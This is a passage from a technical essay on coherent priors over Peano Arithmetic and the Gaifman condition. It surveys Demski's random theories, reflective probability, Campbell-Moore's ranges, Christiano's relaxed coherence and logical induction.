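Suppose P is coherent and approximable and gives every true Π1 sentence probability 1. To run the search, we must find out which of two limits is positive. An ordinary computer cannot always do this, but an imaginary machine that can look up whether any program halts can. It tries pairs of a positive bound q and a stage m, and looks up whether the estimates ever fall below q after stage m. Whatever such a machine can compute is approximable, so the search gives us an approximable, complete and consistent extension X of PA. X contains every true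 Π1 sentence, because their negations have probability 0.

We now give every sentence in X the value 1 and every other sentence the value 0. This assignment meets both assumptions of the Sawin–Demski proof. With ε = 1/2, the proof gives a true sentence G whose value is at most 1/2 and therefore 0. We can round all the estimates to 0 or 1, so the estimates for G are 0 at every stage after some m. That fact is a true Π1 sentence, so X contains it. But PA proves that it implies G, so X also contains G, which contradicts G having the value 0.

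An arithmetically definable prior can still be coherent and give every true Π1 sentence probability 1. Feferman's construction provides one if it starts from PA and all true Π1 sentences. The table compares the three requirements.

| Requirement on a prior over PA | Computable? | Approximable? | Arithmetically definable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coherent | No | Yes | Yes |
| Coherent, with probability 1 for every true Π1 sentence | No | No | Yes |
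| Coherent, with the Gaifman condition | No | No | No |

Garrabrant and colleagues also credit Sawin and Demski with a related result: if a reasoner's probabilities are weakly coherent, satisfy Gaifman inductivity and avoid dogmatism, then no algorithm can approximate them. If non-dogmatism excludes probability 1 for every unprovable sentence, it conflicts with Gaifman inductivity even without the demand for approximability, because inductivity requires certainty that PA is consistent. The sentence G is more worrying than this certainty about an unprovable truth, because with G the reasoner almost rules out something true.

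### Gaifman and Snir's restriction

Gaifman and Snir avoid the impossibility result with a weaker definition of computability. They call a probability recursive, or computable, if an algorithm can calculate its values on elementary sentences, which are combinations of simple empirical statements such as "raven 0 is black and raven 1 is not". The Gaifman condition then determines its values on all other sentences.

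The coins-only prior for ravens is computable in this sense. It gives the sentence about ravens 0 and 1 probability 1/4, and the probability of any other elementary sentence can be found by a similar count of cases. Conditional probabilities, such as the probability that raven 10 is black given the first ten colours, are computable too. But the prior also gives every truth of arithmetic probability 1, and no algorithm can calculate the probabilities of all arithmetic sentences.

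Gaifman and Snir use this definition to study how complex a prior must be to avoid dogmatism. They prove that a prior must become harder to define to give positive probability to wider classes of consistent sentences. One can always make a definable prior less dogmatic by making it more complex.

Mercier and colleagues object that the restriction removes the reason for including arithmetic in the language. They start from the philosopher Hilary Putnam's demands that the language of inductive logic be rich enough to express scientific hypotheses and that its probabilities be accessible enough to use. The elementary sentences contain no arithmetic apart from numerals, so a definition that covers only them returns us to roughly the simple language Carnap used.

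The objection is decisive if the aim is to represent uncertainty about arithmetic, because Gaifman and Snir's reasoners are certain about arithmetic. It is weaker if the aim is to predict observations, because an algorithm can compute those predictions when the prior is computable in their sense. The reasoner still has no general way to calculate the probabilities of laws and other quantified hypotheses.

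Mercier and colleagues also consider requiring definability only for arithmetical sentences up to some fixed level, such as Σ5. This is possible because a formula of arithmetic can define truth for any one level, though no formula can define it for all levels. But a computable prior would then cover only arithmetical sentences with bounded quantifiers, as in "some x below 100", and a finite calculation can settle those sentences anyway.

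## How did MIRI's proposals manage without it?

A coherent prior over PA that gave probability 1 to the standard model would satisfy the Gaifman condition. Any coherent prior that a computer can approximate must therefore give some probability to nonstandard models. MIRI researchers and their collaborators worked on several such priors between 2012 and 2016. These priors differ in how much probability they give to nonstandard models and in what the reasoner can still learn.

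### Demski's random theories

In *Logical Prior Probability*, Demski (2012) builds a theory by drawing sentences at random. A simple grammar generates each sentence, choosing every symbol with a fixed probability, so short sentences tend to come up more often than long ones. The process runs forever, keeping each sentence that is consistent with those already kept and discarding the others. The prior probability of φ is the chance that the process ever keeps φ.

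Demski's process starts with no axioms, but we can get a prior over PA directly by starting it with PA's axioms. Garrabrant and colleagues credit Demski with first formally stating the requirement that a reasoner give positive probability to every consistent theory whose axioms a computer can list, such as PA.

The resulting probabilities are coherent because, with probability 1, a run contains all the theorems of PA and exactly one of φ and ¬φ for every sentence φ. Every sentence comes up repeatedly, and if φ contradicts the sentences kept so far, those sentences imply ¬φ, so the process will keep ¬φ the next time it comes up. If PA proves that φ and ψ are not both true, a run contains φ ∨ ψ exactly when it contains one of the two, so the probability of φ ∨ ψ is the sum of the probabilities of φ and ψ.

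The random process can draw "PA is inconsistent" first. PA does not refute this sentence, so the process keeps it, and its probability is at least the chance of drawing it first. The same argument works for any sentence that PA does not refute, so the prior is non-dogmatic and therefore incompatible with the Gaifman condition.

Demski acknowledges the cost: the probability of a universal statement does not go to 1 as the reasoner sees more and more of its instances. He adds that this fits the semantics of first-order logic, where "every x" covers objects without names too. To see how it affects the ravens, add "black" to the language of PA and consider this sentence:

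"Some number c codes a proof of 0 = 1 from PA, every raven below c is black, and raven c is not black."

PA proves of each ordinary number that it codes no such proof, so c must be larger than all of them. The sentence therefore implies that raven 0, raven 1, raven 2 and so on are black, but it contradicts the law that all ravens are black. It is consistent with PA, so it has some positive probability u. Observing black ravens never lowers its probability, so the probability of the law can never rise above P(law)/(P(law) + u). This holds for every coherent, non-dogmatic prior over PA with an extra predicate.

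No algorithm can run Demski's process exactly. As *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* points out, checking for contradictions takes a halting oracle, the imaginary machine that can look up whether any program halts. Demski's program approximates the process as follows:

1. Draw sentences at random, and after each draw spend a time t searching for a contradiction.
2. If the search finds one, drop the latest sentence.
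3. When φ or ¬φ enters the theory, record which it was.
4. Increase t and start again with an empty theory.

The share of runs that end with φ converges to P(φ). Runs with overlooked contradictions become rarer as t grows, so their effect on the total fades.

Demski hoped that these approximations would also behave sensibly before they converge. If a universal statement has a proof too long to find in the available time, the program treats it like a statement with no proof, and its probability still tends to rise as more instances are confirmed. He could not make this precise without further assumptions about the approximation.

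A second weakness concerns statistical laws. Hahn (2013), in *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, a note from a MIRI workshop that December, credits Paul Christiano with noticing it. Suppose the reasoner learns that exactly 90% of 10¹⁰⁰ logically unrelated sentences φ(1), φ(2) and so on are true. Each should then have probability of about 0.9. But Demski's process in effect flips a fair coin for each sentence as it comes up. After about 2 · 10⁹⁹ flips it has used up the 10⁹⁹ false ones, and it must make all the rest true. Sentences with short descriptions tend to come up early, so their probability stays near 1/2. The reasoner therefore expects simple cases to be exceptions far more often than others, only because they are simple to write down.

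### Probabilities about probabilities

In 2013 Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász looked for a prior that could describe itself. Tarski's theorem rules out a formula that picks out the true sentences of its own language. They asked whether a language could instead contain a symbol for its own probabilities and found that it could, which MIRI described as a "loophole" in the theorem. Yudkowsky (2013) gives the motive in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*: an AI system that builds a successor should be able to trust the successor's mathematics as much as its own, but ordinary proof systems cannot establish their own soundness.

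The four researchers add a symbol P to the language and require the following reflection principle for every sentence φ of the extended language and all rational numbers a and b:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

The reasoner thus knows each of its own probabilities to within any margin, but does not always know the exact value. To see why the margin is needed, take a sentence G for which the axioms prove

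G ↔ P(G) < 1/2.

If P(G) were below 1/2, the principle would give probability 1 to "P(G) < 1/2", and therefore to G. If P(G) were above 1/2, the principle would give probability 1 to "P(G) > 1/2", and G would have probability 0. Both cases are contradictory, so P(G) is exactly 1/2. The reasoner cannot be certain of this, because "P(G) = 1/2" implies that G is false, and G would then have probability 0.

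The Gaifman condition would make the reasoner certain that P(G) is exactly 1/2. Since P(G) is 1/2, the reflection principle gives probability 1 to "P(G) is within 1/n of 1/2" for each n, and coherence gives probability 1 to every finite conjunction of these sentences. The Gaifman condition then gives probability 1 to "P(G) is within 1/n of 1/2 for every n". The only such value is 1/2, so "P(G) = 1/2" has probability 1 and G has probability 0, contradicting P(G) = 1/2. Therefore, no coherent prior can satisfy both the reflection principle and the Gaifman condition.

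Nonstandard models make the principle possible. G has probability 1/2, so half of the probability goes to models in which P(G) is below 1/2 by less than 1/n for every ordinary number n, but by at least 1/N for some nonstandard number N. Yudkowsky describes the same effect for a sentence equivalent to "you assign this sentence a probability below 30%". The reasoner thinks there is about a 30% chance that its probability for the sentence is slightly under 0.3, and about a 70% chance that it is slightly over. Replying to readers of the post, one of the researchers called this a modest limitation and compared it to programming, where one should not rely on exact comparisons of decimal numbers.

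The existence proof uses a fixed-point theorem and gives no way to compute P. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution*, a later post on joint work with Sam Eisenstat, shows that some approximable priors satisfy the principle too.

In *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* (2015), Campbell-Moore states that the 2013 construction violates the Gaifman condition, and credits the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb with pointing this out. Her example is a sentence ε that is equivalent to "P(ε) < 1". If P(ε) were below 1, the principle would give ε probability 1, so P(ε) must be 1. The statement "for some n, P(ε) is at most 1 − 1/n" is equivalent to ε, so it also has probability 1. But for each particular n, the principle gives probability 1 to "P(ε) is above 1 − 1/n", so "P(ε) is at most 1 − 1/n" has probability 0.

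The two sides of the Gaifman condition differ by 1, the largest possible gap. All the probability goes to nonstandard models, and the reasoner is certain that P(ε), its own probability for ε, is below 1 when it is actually 1. Campbell-Moore finds the same kind of failure in the final stage of a construction that Leitgeb published in 2012.

The sentence ε also limits how far the reasoner can trust itself. If the axioms can express the statement "P is coherent and satisfies the reflection principle", they prove that it implies P(ε) = 1, by the argument just given. But the reasoner assigns probability 0 to "P(ε) = 1", so it must also assign probability 0 to that statement, even though the statement is true. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves a result of this kind, which weakens the case for using the principle to build self-trusting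 AI systems.

### Campbell-Moore's ranges

Campbell-Moore keeps a version of the Gaifman condition by letting some sentences have a range of probabilities instead of a single value. She adapts the philosopher Saul Kripke's theory of truth, which leaves paradoxical sentences without a truth value. Her construction starts with a set of possible worlds whose only numbers are the ordinary natural numbers. Each world has a probability measure over the worlds, which represents what the reasoner would believe in that world.

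In her example, someone draws a ball from an urn with 30 yellow, 30 blue and 30 red balls and tells the reasoner only whether it is yellow. In the world where the ball is blue, the reasoner gives probability 1/2 to the blue world and 1/2 to the red one. The construction assigns truth values in stages, first to "the ball is blue" at every world, then to "the probability of blue is 1/2", and then to "it is certain that the probability of blue is 1/2". At each stage, it settles a claim about a sentence's probability only if the worlds where that sentence already has a truth value are enough to decide the claim. If a sentence is true in worlds with total probability 1/3, false in another 1/3 and unsettled in the rest, its probability lies between 1/3 and 2/3.

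If the construction starts with nothing settled, a sentence such as G never gets a truth value, so its probability is the range from 0 to 1. Campbell-Moore proves that if the measures are countably additive, then once the stages stop changing, the lower and upper ends of the ranges each satisfy the equation in the Gaifman condition. The lower ends do so because ∃x φ(x) counts as true at a world exactly when at least one of φ(0), φ(1), φ(2), … does.

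Campbell-Moore's method solves the problem of self-reference, but its ranges break some familiar laws of probability. For example, "G or not G" has a lower probability of 0. The construction also gives every true sentence of pure arithmetic probability 1, so the collapse theorem applies and no algorithm can approximate the probabilities. Her axioms for the system are complete only with an added rule that derives "every x has φ" from the infinitely many premises φ(0), φ(1), φ(2), ...

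### Christiano's relaxed coherence

A coherent reasoner knows every theorem, however long its proof. Christiano's 2014 report, *Non-omniscience, probabilistic inference, and metamathematics*, drops this requirement. According to the abstract in MIRI's announcement, the report proposes a tractable algorithm for assigning probabilities to first-order sentences and updating those probabilities on observations. The main difficulty was relaxing logical consistency enough for a reasoner with limited resources while keeping useful inferences and correct updating. Christiano also treats mathematical theories as hidden structure behind physical observations, so observations can be evidence about abstract mathematical facts. The abstract does not mention the Gaifman condition. Garrabrant and colleagues list the report among proposals that apply the rule "if φ implies ψ, then P(φ) ≤ P(ψ)" only once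 the reasoner has proved the implication.

Hahn's note describes a way to relax coherence that Christiano, Hahn and others had considered at the December 2013 workshop. They imagine a mathematician who keeps only a finite set S of sentences in mind, and they require the following:

- A trivially true sentence has probability 1.
- P(φ) = P(φ ∧ ψ) + P(φ ∧ ¬ψ) whenever S contains all these sentences.
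- P(φ) = P(ψ) if φ and ψ are equivalent and a proof of this uses only sentences in S.

Such a mathematician can be certain of the axioms of PA and still doubt a theorem whose proofs all need sentences outside S.

The Gaifman condition has no sensible counterpart for a finite S. If S contains the instances φ(0) to φ(1000), applying the condition to those alone would make "some x has φ" as probable as "at least one of the numbers 0 to 1000 has φ". The mathematician would then be certain that if any number has φ, some number from 0 to 1000 does.

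The participants wanted the probabilities to approach a coherent limit as S grows to include all sentences. They also wanted every sentence of length ℓ to have probability at least 2^(−ℓ) unless coherence forces it to be 0. If we take coherence to include the axioms of PA, these requirements give "PA is inconsistent" a positive probability in the limit, so the limit violates the Gaifman condition.

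Christiano suggested choosing the coherent assignment on S that maximises an entropy-like sum weighted towards short sentences. Entropy measures uncertainty, so this assignment is meant to be no more certain than coherence requires. Hahn's note gives the sum as Σ μ(φ) P(φ) log P(φ), with μ(φ) = 2^(−length of φ), but this lacks entropy's minus sign, so maximising it would favour probabilities of 0 and 1. Hahn presents Christiano's suggestion only as a promising idea, and none of the workshop's ideas was a complete proposal.

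### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise, so a probability of 0.4 on day n means that anyone can buy or sell the share for 40 cents that day. A slow process prints the theorems of PA one after another. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

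A computable reasoner can meet this criterion. For any single trader, there are prices at which it has nothing to gain by buying or selling. Each day, the algorithm combines a growing number of traders into one large trader and sets prices that leave the large trader with almost nothing to gain.

Under the criterion, a trader's profit depends on what its holdings could be worth given the theorems printed so far, which keeps the reasoner from becoming certain that PA is consistent. Suppose the price of "PA is inconsistent" tended to 0. A trader could buy one share when the price fell below 1/2 dollar, another when it fell below 1/4, another below 1/8 and so on. The total cost would stay under $1, but the number of shares would grow without limit. PA never refutes the sentence, so each share could still pay $1, and this would count as unlimited profit. The price must therefore stay above some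 positive number.

Someone who buys "PA is consistent" at 90 cents never collects the $1, because PA never proves the sentence. Traders therefore can't profit by bidding the price up to $1.

The same argument works for every sentence that PA does not refute. The limiting probabilities are therefore non-dogmatic, and they are also coherent, so they violate the Gaifman condition just as Demski's prior does.

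A reasoner can still get much of what it could want from certainty that PA is consistent. Let f be any computable function, however fast it grows, and let Cₙ be the sentence "no proof of 0 = 1 from PA has at most f(n) symbols". The price of Cₙ on day n tends to $1. Each Cₙ can be proved in PA by checking every proof of at most f(n) symbols, but if f grows quickly, this takes vastly longer than n days. The prices rise anyway, because if the price of Cₙ on day n kept falling below 99 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy a share, wait for the sentence to be proved and collect at least a cent of profit.

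Suppose an efficient algorithm generates a list of programs that never halt. The probability that a logical inductor assigns on day n to "the nth program halts within f(n) steps" tends to 0, even if PA cannot prove that any of these programs runs forever. For any fixed bound, the limiting probability that a contradiction in PA or a halting step appears within that bound is 0. The remaining doubt about PA's consistency concerns only proofs longer than every ordinary natural number.

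Logical inductors also learn the kind of statistical regularity that Hahn asked for in the note. If late digits of π are hard to predict, the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" on day n approaches 10 cents. A fully coherent prior such as Demski's gives each of these sentences probability 0 or 1 from the start, because PA proves or disproves each one.

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses its computing resources inefficiently and does not select which questions to work on. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how quickly the prices converge. A reasoner may therefore take an extremely long time to become nearly certain of even the bounded statements Cₙ.
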